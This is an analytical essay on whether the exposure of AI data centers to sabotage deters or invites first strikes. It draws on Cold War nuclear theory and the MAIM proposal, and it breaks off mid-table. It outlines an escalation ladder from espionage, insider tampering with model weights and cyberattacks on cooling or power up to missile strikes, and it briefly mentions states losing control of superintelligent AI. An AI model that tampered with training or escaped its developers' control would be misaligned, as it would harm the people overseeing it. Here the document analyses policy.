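# Mutual Vulnerability and First-Strike Incentives in AI Deterrence

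## Deterrence, first strikes and large AI compute sites

Companies and governments train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in large data centers, which house specialized chips and have their own power supplies and cooling. Strategists have begun to discuss these compute sites as military targets, because a state could stop a rival's AI project by disabling the data center where it runs. Their vocabulary comes mostly from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, American analysts worked out when the power to destroy deters two enemies from attacking and when it pushes them to attack.

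Both sides of the dispute over AI deterrence start from the claim that compute sites are easy to attack, but they disagree about whether this makes war less or more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argues that it favors peace, because sensible states won't race to AI dominance if their rivals can wreck the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Other strategists think it makes war more likely, because if one strike can knock out a rival's program, whoever strikes first gains and each government has a reason to hurry.

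### Deterrence by retaliation and by denial

Deterrence means discouraging an enemy from attacking by changing what it expects an attack to bring. In deterrence by retaliation, the defender threatens to strike back hard enough that the enemy would regret even a successful attack. Nuclear missiles aimed at cities deter in this way. In deterrence by denial, the defender convinces the enemy that an attack would probably fail to achieve its aim. An air defense that shoots down most incoming bombers can do this even if its owner cannot hit back.

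Threatening to sabotage an AI project is closer to deterrence by denial than to retaliation, because a state that expects to lose its data center before the work is complete has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for threats against assets unrelated to AI, which is ordinary retaliation.

### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the most extreme form of deterrence by retaliation. Each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. This requires each side's population to be exposed to attack and its weapons to be able to survive one. Leaving cities exposed while protecting missiles seems perverse, and American analysts took more than a decade after 1945 to arrive at the idea.

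Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation paper that *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959, argued that deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive an attack and can still retaliate. He was disputing a common assumption of 1950s commentators, that neither superpower would dare start a war once both had hydrogen bombs. Counting each side's bombs was a poor way to judge deterrence, he argued, because an attacker would aim at them. A journalist had claimed that ten obsolete American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to hold off ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even with the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, a bomber's chance of surviving was on the order of one in a million. Survival was only one of six requirements.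 The force also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses and destroy a target that might have shelters of its own.

The American bomber force of the day was unlikely to pass such a test. Michael Gerson, in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), describes an earlier study in which Wohlstetter's team examined the plan to move bombers to overseas bases in a crisis. The aircraft would have stood close together, near the bases' fuel tanks. The team estimated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent there.

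If both sides are that vulnerable, Wohlstetter wrote, the situation resembles an old Western gun duel. The man who shoots first survives, and shooting first is his only reasonable hope of surviving, so the two may fight even if neither wants to. The economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the same point at the start of their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), writing that the most harmful feature of the strategic weapons of the time was the enormous advantage they might give to the side that started a war.

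Weapons that could survive a first strike would not have been enough for deterrence. Retaliation deters only if it would do serious harm, so a country that could shield its people could attack without much fear. Wohlstetter noted that a government with a leakproof air defense could credibly threaten massive retaliation over even minor provocations, because it would run no risk in carrying out the threat. If both sides had such a defense, neither could deter the other.

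In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) likened two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He concluded that "inhumane" weapons, which could kill civilians but not destroy the enemy's missiles, were in one respect better to own because they did not tempt either side to strike first. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, reasoned similarly when he told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces of their own. He said the Soviets would not consider attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable to an American attack. The 1972 treaty restricting defenses against ballistic missiles also grew out of this reasoning.

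In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, told President Eisenhower to expect a period in which each superpower could destroy the other no matter who struck first. The panel called that period one of "instability" and urged the government to postpone it for as long as possible. Later strategists called the same condition stable. The current dispute over compute sites in some ways resembles that disagreement.

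There are reasons to be careful with the borrowed theory. Gerson points out in Colby and Gerson that American analysts assumed, on little if any evidence, that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerable weapons as Americans did. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critique of Schelling's ideas and their use, notes that he advocated coercion alongside strategic stability, and that the United States pursued both even though they often conflicted. Anyone who applies the model to AI has to guess how a foreign government thinks about data centers, with much less history to go on.

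### Crises, arms races and the motives for striking early

Crisis stability means that no one in a crisis feels pressure to attack for fear of being attacked, and arms-race stability means that no one feels pressure to keep building weapons. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) combines the two in a working definition of strategic stability, which it acknowledges is among the narrowest definitions available.

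Missile submarines are the usual example of a weapon that makes a crisis more stable. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the US Navy in the late 1950s, argued that forces the enemy could not find would "gain time to think in periods of tension." American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* uses the dreadnought as its example of an unstable arms race. This British battleship of the 1900s set off a naval contest with Germany that lasted until the First World War. Rivals can have crisis stability without arms-race stability, since two countries might spend heavily on submarines for decades while neither is tempted to strike first.

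An example with invented numbers shows where the incentive to strike first comes from. Suppose a government scores peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the rival attacks, so striking first looks better once it puts that probability above 40 percent. Now suppose both sides move their weapons to submarines. Striking first then barely helps, and each side scores it at −90, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. The first-strike advantage, meaning the difference between the scores for striking first and being struck first, has shrunk from 60 points to 10.

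The rival makes the same calculation. If one side grows more afraid, the other has more reason to expect an attack and so finds attacking first more attractive, which gives the frightened side even more to fear. An advantage in striking first therefore makes war more likely even when both sides have it. This is why Schelling thought both superpowers should want to reduce that advantage, even if doing so somewhat weakened their own ability to strike first.

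An attack driven by this fear is preemptive, meaning that the attacker thinks its rival is about to strike. Israel's assault in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert is the textbook case. A state launches a preventive attack when its rival is growing stronger and waiting looks worse than acting, even though the rival is not about to strike. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osiraq in 1981 was preventive.

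Eisenhower's government distinguished between preventive and preemptive war. In 1954 it considered a study recommending that the United States think about deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before the balance shifted. Eisenhower rejected the idea, but his war plans called for American bombers to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. An article from the Carnegie Council reports that the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war. The article adds that preventive wars are common, judging by the reasons attackers give.

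A strike on a half-built AI project would resemble Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor much more than its 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massed in the Sinai. Crisis stability therefore covers only part of the danger. A government might attack a data center in a period of calm because of the capabilities it expects its rival to have in two years.

### The parts of a compute site

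The effect of such an attack would depend on what it hits. An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on a huge number of chips. Once training ends, the same site or a similar one runs the model for users.

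If an attacker destroys a site's chips, the site loses all its computing capacity. The owner then has to buy replacements, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make chips fit for the most advanced models.

Power reaches the chips through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A site that loses power is otherwise unharmed, but it stays idle until somebody repairs the supply. Repairs can be slow because transformers can take years to replace, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe of the wider grid. Losing cooling is more urgent, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Operators have to shut the chips down quickly or risk ruining them.

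Outsiders tend to forget the network. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Without those links, the computers can still do smaller jobs separately, but they cannot continue the large training run.

AI projects also depend on their engineers, who find faulty chips, restart stalled runs and know much about the system that nobody has written down. Losing them would slow the project even if the machinery were intact. A hostile government may prefer to leave them in place and recruit or extort one, since an insider can do damage that is hard to tell from ordinary failure.

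Unlike the rest of the site, the stored weights are a file, so a developer can keep copies in another city or in a vault. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, so if a run stops suddenly, they lose only the work done since the last save. If a thief copies the weights, the owner still has the original. Backups protect less well against tampering, because if an intruder secretly corrupts the weights or the training data, every later backup contains the fault.

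A missile that destroys a compute site removes the means of training the next model until someone manufactures, ships and installs replacement chips and electrical transformers. The site's owner can still use its last model if it has a copy and enough chips elsewhere to run it.

Nuclear theory does not settle how to classify a large AI compute site. Schelling wanted populations exposed and weapons protected, and a compute site has features of both. It may be like a city, so valuable that its owner could not bear to lose it. Its exposure would then make it a hostage, which should be stabilizing. Or it may be like a bomber base in 1955, a source of military power whose exposure invites a first strike. Much of the argument about AI deterrence depends on which comparison is right, and that depends on what the AI at the site could do for its owner.

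### Why it might matter who is first

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state with sole possession of it could speed up all later military invention. Their examples are sensors that would reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean and a missile defense able to block a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken the second-strike capability on which MAD depends. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could dominate its rivals.

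The route Hendrycks and colleagues describe is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In their example, the owner of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. An equally skilled rival that started six months late would then begin about four and a half years of progress behind. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that the leading state might lose control of what it builds, which would put its rivals in danger whether the project succeeded or failed.

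This premise is contested, and it depends on several conditions. AI systems have to become able to do the research without people. Progress has to continue rather than level off, as it does in many technologies. New designs have to become working weapons, which takes factories and testing however easy the design work becomes. The rival also has to fail to catch up, whether through its own research or by stealing the weights. Someone who doubts any one of these conditions can still think AI is enormously valuable and expect states to compete hard over it, but the case for bombing a data center becomes much weaker.

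A government convinced that its rival is months away from permanent dominance could act on that conviction even if it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that such fears in the early nuclear age led Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and led the United States to seriously consider crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

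## The case that mutual exposure keeps the peace

In 2024 some American strategists proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said on a Lawfare podcast that this plan was one reason he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He and his co-authors thought the plan would probably fail because other states would sabotage it.

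### Why a rival would want to stop the project

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* bases the argument on the claim that superintelligence would endanger the rivals of the state that built it, whether or not its developer kept control of it. A rival government therefore has a motive for sabotage even if it doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

The usual ways of reassuring a frightened rival also stop working. A country with a new weapon can promise to use it only in self-defense. But in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure Russia. Even a sincere promise would not help if the rival fears that the engineers will lose control of the system.

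Not every state would fear the two dangers equally. Britain might not mind a superintelligence firmly in American hands, but it would have as much reason as China to fear one that nobody controlled. The dilemma also leaves out an outcome in which the developer keeps control and other countries get a dependable share of the benefits. Hendrycks allowed for this in the podcast, where he said he expected states to block superintelligence unless someone built it on more agreeable terms, with clear benefit sharing or a multilateral project, which he thought would come much later. The argument therefore applies to one state's bid for sole possession.

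A trailing state would not resort to sabotage out of fear alone if it could catch up by working harder. In a Washington speech reported by Fortune (2025), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of the paper's authors, explained why it might not be able to. He imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States. In most contests, a gap that small would leave a fairly stable balance of power. But if AI progress accelerates steeply past some point, the follower never catches up, and Schmidt said it would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centers.

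Several critics, including Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, have questioned whether governments have enough foresight to think this way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. That is a good reason to expect that plans for disabling data centers exist, but a weaker reason to expect a president to approve one against a nuclear power, since that decision belongs to politicians who may not believe in superintelligence.

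### Why the developer could not protect itself in time

The next claim is that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centers used for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A government could not build such a site in secret either. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also thought one unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging program, would let Chinese intelligence learn nearly everything happening at the leading American companies. Chinese agencies could also pressure researchers with family in China.

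Protection is possible but slow. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. Hendrycks also thinks it would take many years to develop security good enough to keep out a superpower's spies. Companies might have to dismiss foreign researchers and require everyone else to hold a security clearance, and they would lose much of their talent as a result.

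A developer that is months ahead cannot spend years on fortifications without losing its lead. The claim about protection therefore depends on fortification taking longer than the lead lasts, and it would fail if someone found a cheap, fast way to secure a site or if one country were already many years ahead. If the claim holds, a government planning a bid for dominance faces deterrence by denial, because it has to assume that its rivals want to stop it and will have the chance to do so before it finishes.

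### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe steps between peace and all-out war. The one Hendrycks and colleagues describe for AI begins with espionage. Before a state can disable a project, it has to find out where the important work happens and how far along it is. Hendrycks wanted the United States to spy more on foreign AI projects. He doubted that China needed to do more, because he considered American AI companies "basically an open book."

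Covert sabotage is the next step. An insider could tamper with the model's weights or training data, or hackers could degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010.

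If covert methods do too little, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. This shuts the site down, and the owner knows it was attacked. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that missile strikes would be "pretty needless" because he thought disabling the power plant would generally be enough.

Next comes kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction with missiles, bombs or saboteurs on the ground. Hendrycks and colleagues call it probably unnecessary, and in a Q&A they deny advocating attacks. Schmidt's speech gave bombing much more prominence. At the top of the escalation ladder are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI or escalates toward conventional or nuclear war.

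The order makes sense for two nuclear-armed states. A government can ignore covert sabotage, or pretend to, without looking weak at home, but it would find that much harder after a missile strike. The upper steps also support the lower ones, because a developer that secures its network still has to worry about missiles.

The more secret an act of sabotage is, the less the victim can learn from it about what will happen next. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the early steps as warnings that show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further, but an engineer who blames a failed training run on faulty software won't receive the warning. The attacker could admit responsibility in private, but this would invite an investigation and might reveal how it got in.

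Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, set out similar steps in a 2026 report, *Superpowers and AGI*, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He considered what the United States should do if China were the first to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human reasoning. He proposed sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and treated bombing as the last and most dangerous option. The report is one analyst's work, not government policy, but it supports the prediction that strategists will consider sabotage once they imagine their own country falling behind.

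### A default condition that needs upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It requires no treaty, because the data centers are already exposed and the agencies able to attack them already exist. Governments only have to recognize their situation.

That last condition is demanding, because a threat deters only a government that has thought about it. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was discussing the idea. Judging by its policy since then, the American government does not seem to expect sabotage. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the administration, cites a November 2025 executive order that describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan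 Project. It also quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins."

Supporters of MAIM can reply that these are slogans about economic leadership. No state has openly begun an intelligence recursion, which supporters regard as the main trigger for sabotage, so the time for serious threats may not have come. This is a fair answer, but it means nobody has tested the default condition. The lack of known attacks on AI projects so far is therefore very weak evidence of whether deterrence works.

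In a 2026 talk, transcribed by the blog Meaning in History in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Schmidt said that a year earlier he had put China one to two years behind in the race, but that the most recent analysis put it within six months. This is about the gap in his bombing scenario. None of the three authors appears to have withdrawn or revised the case for MAIM in 2026. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, wrote about a separate danger, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

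Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the default condition would be safe if left alone, so they propose several ways to maintain it. They want governments to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a cooling system for the start of a general war. They also want governments to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they have an option short of missiles. Finally, they would discourage states from heavily protecting their sites, a restraint they compare to the Cold War limits on missile defense.

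Another proposal is to build large data centers far from cities. Nuclear planners had a similar idea called city avoidance, which meant aiming weapons at military bases and sparing urban populations. For AI, the power supply matters as much as the site, because disabling a power plant that serves both a data center and a city could leave homes and hospitals without electricity.

States would also keep dangerous projects apart from ordinary AI services. A rival could then attack an attempt at intelligence recursion without disabling the chatbots and business software that millions of people use, and the owners of ordinary data centers would have less to fear. The separation would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both kinds of work and a company can switch between them without any outwardly visible change.

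Inspection could help with that problem. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are, as well as AI-assisted inspections of data centers. The most cooperative arrangement would be a joint off-switch that would let participating states halt a project without attacking it. Each country would then be exposed by agreement, and its rivals would have less need to keep hackers inside its networks.

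Building data centers in remote places has a drawback that supporters of the idea do not emphasize. Hendrycks wants threats to be believable and to carry as little risk of escalation as possible, and an attack that harms few civilians is easier to threaten. But it is also easier to carry out by mistake or on poor evidence. In Schelling's terms, a data center in the desert is a less valuable hostage than one that half an economy depends on, and more like an exposed bomber base, which invites a first strike.

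### Preemption in place of retaliation

Many early critics tested MAIM against the requirements of MAD, such as reliable retaliation and forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think this was a mistake. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disrupts a project when it sees the project as an imminent threat. They compare this to how the United States tried to stop Iran's nuclear program without waiting for Iran to attack anyone.

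They call this preemption, although strategists would usually call much of it preventive, like the bombing of Osiraq. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that superintelligence that only one rival possesses is itself an imminent threat to survival. Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly recursive AI self-improvement would produce results. Abecassis has suggested days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

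They argue that because the sabotage does not punish anyone, it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker. This answers an objection from Wildeford and Delaney, who thought the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks would weaken MAIM. A developer whose training runs keep failing can conclude that the next one will probably fail too, even without knowing who is responsible.

Attribution still matters after the sabotage. If China blamed the United States for Russian sabotage, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing, and it would misjudge which government was losing patience. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that denial can work anonymously, but their escalation ladder is also a form of communication, so the victim has to know who is sending the message.

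Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of the other criticisms by arguing that the dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation warned that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence about a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold warned that AI projects are hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems make war more likely. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They think states will resort to sabotage in any case, and that the choice is whether to agree on limits to it.

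This argument is effective against critics who blame MAIM for the fear itself. It is less convincing as a defense of maintaining MAIM, because governments could choose other policies. Stockpiling cyberattacks on data centers and leaving one's own sites exposed both change the odds of conflict, possibly for the worse. A state that had barely considered sabotage might start preparing for it after reading that its rival had adopted sabotage as doctrine.

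Rehman and colleagues also argued that a government that halts its AI program to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a rival this determined. The rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Threats tied to intelligence recursion in particular might push it toward less risky methods. If it continues despite warnings, it reveals its intentions, and other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps."

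That phrase presumably covers serious attacks, perhaps war. Mutual exposure therefore keeps the peace only if the rival backs down before that point. Hendrycks and Khoja believe it would back down, because they do not think any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected so strong a response.

Proponents also expect less of MAIM than the comparison with MAD suggests. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, whereas MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing AI projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Governments will not hurry to let foreign inspectors into their data centers without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage gives them one. It also provides a means of enforcement, which a voluntary halt would lack.

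It is unclear how many years this would take. Hendrycks and Khoja described research on verification as early but promising in September 2025. A year later Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, was less encouraging. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped did not yet exist. If he is right, deterrence would have to hold at least until someone develops it, while AI continues to improve.

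### Whether the exposure has to be mutual

MAD works only if both sides are exposed, but MAIM without retaliation can work when only one side is. If China can reliably wreck an American bid for superintelligence, the United States has less reason to attempt one, whether or not it can wreck a Chinese bid in return. The Iranian example used by Hendrycks and Khoja is one-sided in this way, since Iran had no comparable ability to stop American nuclear programs. Their Russian example is similar, because a country with little advanced AI can threaten other countries' data centers while having few of its own worth attacking. On this account, MAIM between two powers consists of two separate threats, each of which would work without the other.

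Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the comparison refers to shared vulnerabilities, like those of power grids and financial systems. Yet he also says China does not take down the American power grid because the United States would probably do the same to China, which is deterrence by retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "retaliatory response" in their paper's conclusion, so the original argument did not separate the two ideas as cleanly as the later defense does.

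MAIM deters less without retaliation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, and a project to build it costs 10. If sabotage would destroy only the project, starting is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If rivals who stopped the project would also destroy other assets worth 100, the threshold falls to 45 percent. Deterring a government from pursuing a very large prize therefore requires either nearly certain sabotage or additional punishment, which may be why the ladder ends with threats against assets unrelated to AI.

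Mutual exposure also makes it safe for a government to hold back. A government that abandons its own bid needs to know that its rival won't win instead, and being able to disable the rival's project gives it that assurance. If only one country's data centers were exposed, the other could win the race by sabotaging them and continuing its own project. Exposure on both sides also lets each government trade access to its own sites for access to the other's. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race.

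A government with valuable data centers will hesitate to attack someone else's if it expects the same in return. This fear of reprisal protects ordinary AI services from casual attack, but it also makes the threat to sabotage a dangerous project less believable. For MAIM to work between two exposed powers, each must be willing to accept reprisals to prevent a rival's superintelligence, but not for anything less. They must also be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, even though the two may be running on identical chips in the same building.

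## The case that easy attack rewards whoever strikes first

Critics who expect exposed data centers to invite a first strike rely on offense-defense theory, a body of work in political science that predates the debate about AI. Its main claim is that war becomes more likely as attacking becomes easier relative to defending.

### What it means for attack to be easy

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard statement of the theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it doesn't want to attack them. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance. Jervis says the offense has the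 advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

He separates two questions about the balance. The first is how much a defender has to spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces. This mostly affects arms races. If defense is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival can answer that with a smaller one still, and the race dies down. The second is whether, with the weapons both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. This is the question that matters in a crisis.

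Compute sites may be cheap to attack without giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Attackers probably have the cost advantage, since a team of hackers costs far less than the data center whose cooling it might shut down. But striking first helps only if it leaves the rival less able to do harm, and the rival's hackers and missiles are usually somewhere other than its data centers. The claim that exposed compute invites a first strike therefore requires evidence that striking first brings an advantage, as well as evidence that attack is cheaper.

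Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways easy conquest leads to war. He uses "offense dominance" to mean that conquest is easier than usual, since he concedes that it is almost never easier than defense. One of the ways is that moving first brings a greater reward, which he explains with force ratios. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's 1-to-2 inferiority into a 2-to-1 superiority. The surprise achieves little if an attacker needs a 3-to-1 advantage to conquer its neighbor, but it decides the war if 1.5 to 1 is enough.

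Van Evera also expects states to keep more secrets and reach fewer agreements when conquest is easy. A small act of cheating could then have large consequences, so each government wants stricter inspection of the other but becomes more secretive about its own forces. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will push governments into accepting inspections of their data centers. If Van Evera is right, the insecurity this threat creates would also make governments reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in.

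Only some of Van Evera's ten effects carry over to AI. He defines offense as taking and holding territory, and cutting the power to a data center does not take territory. Several of the effects, such as the search for more defensible borders, have no obvious counterpart. The ones that carry over concern surprise, secrecy and windows of opportunity.

### Why fear leaves less time to decide

Jervis begins with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters keep their places, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may chase a rabbit because he doubts that the rest will stay. Jervis points out that the choice also depends on how badly a deserted hunter fares. A man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

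A state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to decide at the same moment as its rival. It can wait to see what the rival does and then respond, so it doesn't have to act on ambiguous signs. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before stopping it. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to intervene early, including in its neighbors' internal affairs.

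Easy attack also shortens the time for decision when leaders expect wars to be quick. They then cannot count on building weapons or finding allies after the fighting starts, so they have to react to a rival's preparations before they know what the preparations are for. Jervis adds that if wars are frequent, leaders become quicker to read unclear evidence as a sign of aggression.

His main example is Europe in 1914. Bismarck's wars had been short, fairly cheap and decisive, and most leaders expected the next one to be similar. Both sides believed that whichever army moved first could push far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilization. Each knew the other believed this, which gave it another reason to hurry. Nobody thought this way about the fleets, because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected ships close to home. The navies therefore prepared to defend themselves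 when war came, while the armies rushed at each other.

The generals acted on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that leaders who had known this would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Van Evera thinks perceived offense dominance is more common than real offense dominance and has larger effects. So if leaders on both sides think a data center is fragile, they can be tempted to strike first even if it isn't.

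### Why mutual assured destruction is consistent with the theory

The nuclear standoff looks like a counterexample. No country can stop a full-scale missile attack, so offense seems to have an enormous advantage, yet the superpowers did not fight each other directly. If mutual vulnerability kept the peace between them, perhaps it would do the same between AI powers.

Jervis answers that secure retaliation has the same effects as a strong defense. Nobody can beat off an attack, but attacking makes no sense because the attacker would perish too. Security is then fairly cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and each side can preserve its second-strike capability by spending much less than the other would have to spend to threaten it. Both sides can have this capability at once, so neither gains by striking first in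 a crisis.

In this account, weapons that an enemy can destroy at their bases, like the bombers Wohlstetter studied, create the incentive to strike first. Jervis observes that bombers and missiles that are easy to destroy only after launch give no one a reason to strike early.

MAIM ensures that data centers are exposed to attack but, unlike MAD, does not depend on keeping the means of retaliation safe. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the Cold War standoff depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalizes first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two work differently, so they cannot cite the Cold War as evidence that MAIM would be stable.

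Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed their bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to use them first. Once leaders did understand, they replaced the vulnerable weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to recognize how exposed their data centers are, but not to protect them heavily. Leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first while being discouraged from reducing the vulnerability that caused it.

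### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still fall victim to it. He illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

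The incentive to strike can be worked out from four possible outcomes, each of which a government scores according to how good or bad it would be:

- w, if both sides wait
- f, if it strikes and the rival does not
- s, if the rival strikes while it waits
- b, if both strike

Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. The expected score for waiting is (1 − p)w + ps, and the expected score for striking is (1 − p)f + pb. Striking looks better when p(b − s) is greater than (1 − p)(w − f), which rearranges to:

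**p > (w − f) / ((w − f) + (b − s))**

The term w − f is the loss from a false alarm, meaning a strike against a rival that was not going to attack. The term b − s is the loss that a strike avoids if the rival was going to attack anyway. The threshold is therefore the first loss divided by the sum of the two.

The formula assumes that both terms are positive. If striking saves nothing, b equals s and no amount of fear makes striking worthwhile. If a government scores f above w, it prefers attack to peace and would strike even without fear. This describes a conqueror and, in some circumstances, a preventive attacker.

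The threshold depends heavily on b. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 0, an unprovoked strike −20 and being struck while waiting −100. If striking hardly helps a side that is also under attack, because both sides have forces that will survive and retaliate, b might be −95. The threshold is then 20/(20 + 5), or 0.8, so a government would have to be 80 percent sure of an attack before it struck. If striking instead spares the government most of the damage, b might be −40, and the threshold falls to 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. The government would then strike at a 25 percent chance of attack, even though it is no more aggressive and values peace just as much as before.

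This does not explain where the suspicion comes from. If each side is certain that the other will wait, p is zero and both wait, however low the threshold. Schelling was interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial fear grows because each side takes account of the other's fear. In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, neither government knows exactly what sort of leaders it faces. Each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other's leaders will attack whatever happens. It divides the remaining 95 percent among three types of leaders, who differ only in how much they would mind making an unnecessary strike.

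| Type of leaders | Chance | Score for striking alone (f) | Threshold if b = −95 | Threshold if b = −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack regardless | 5% | not relevant | none | none |
| Reckless | 10% | −2.5 | 33% | 4% |
| Uneasy | 15% | −8 | 62% | 12% |
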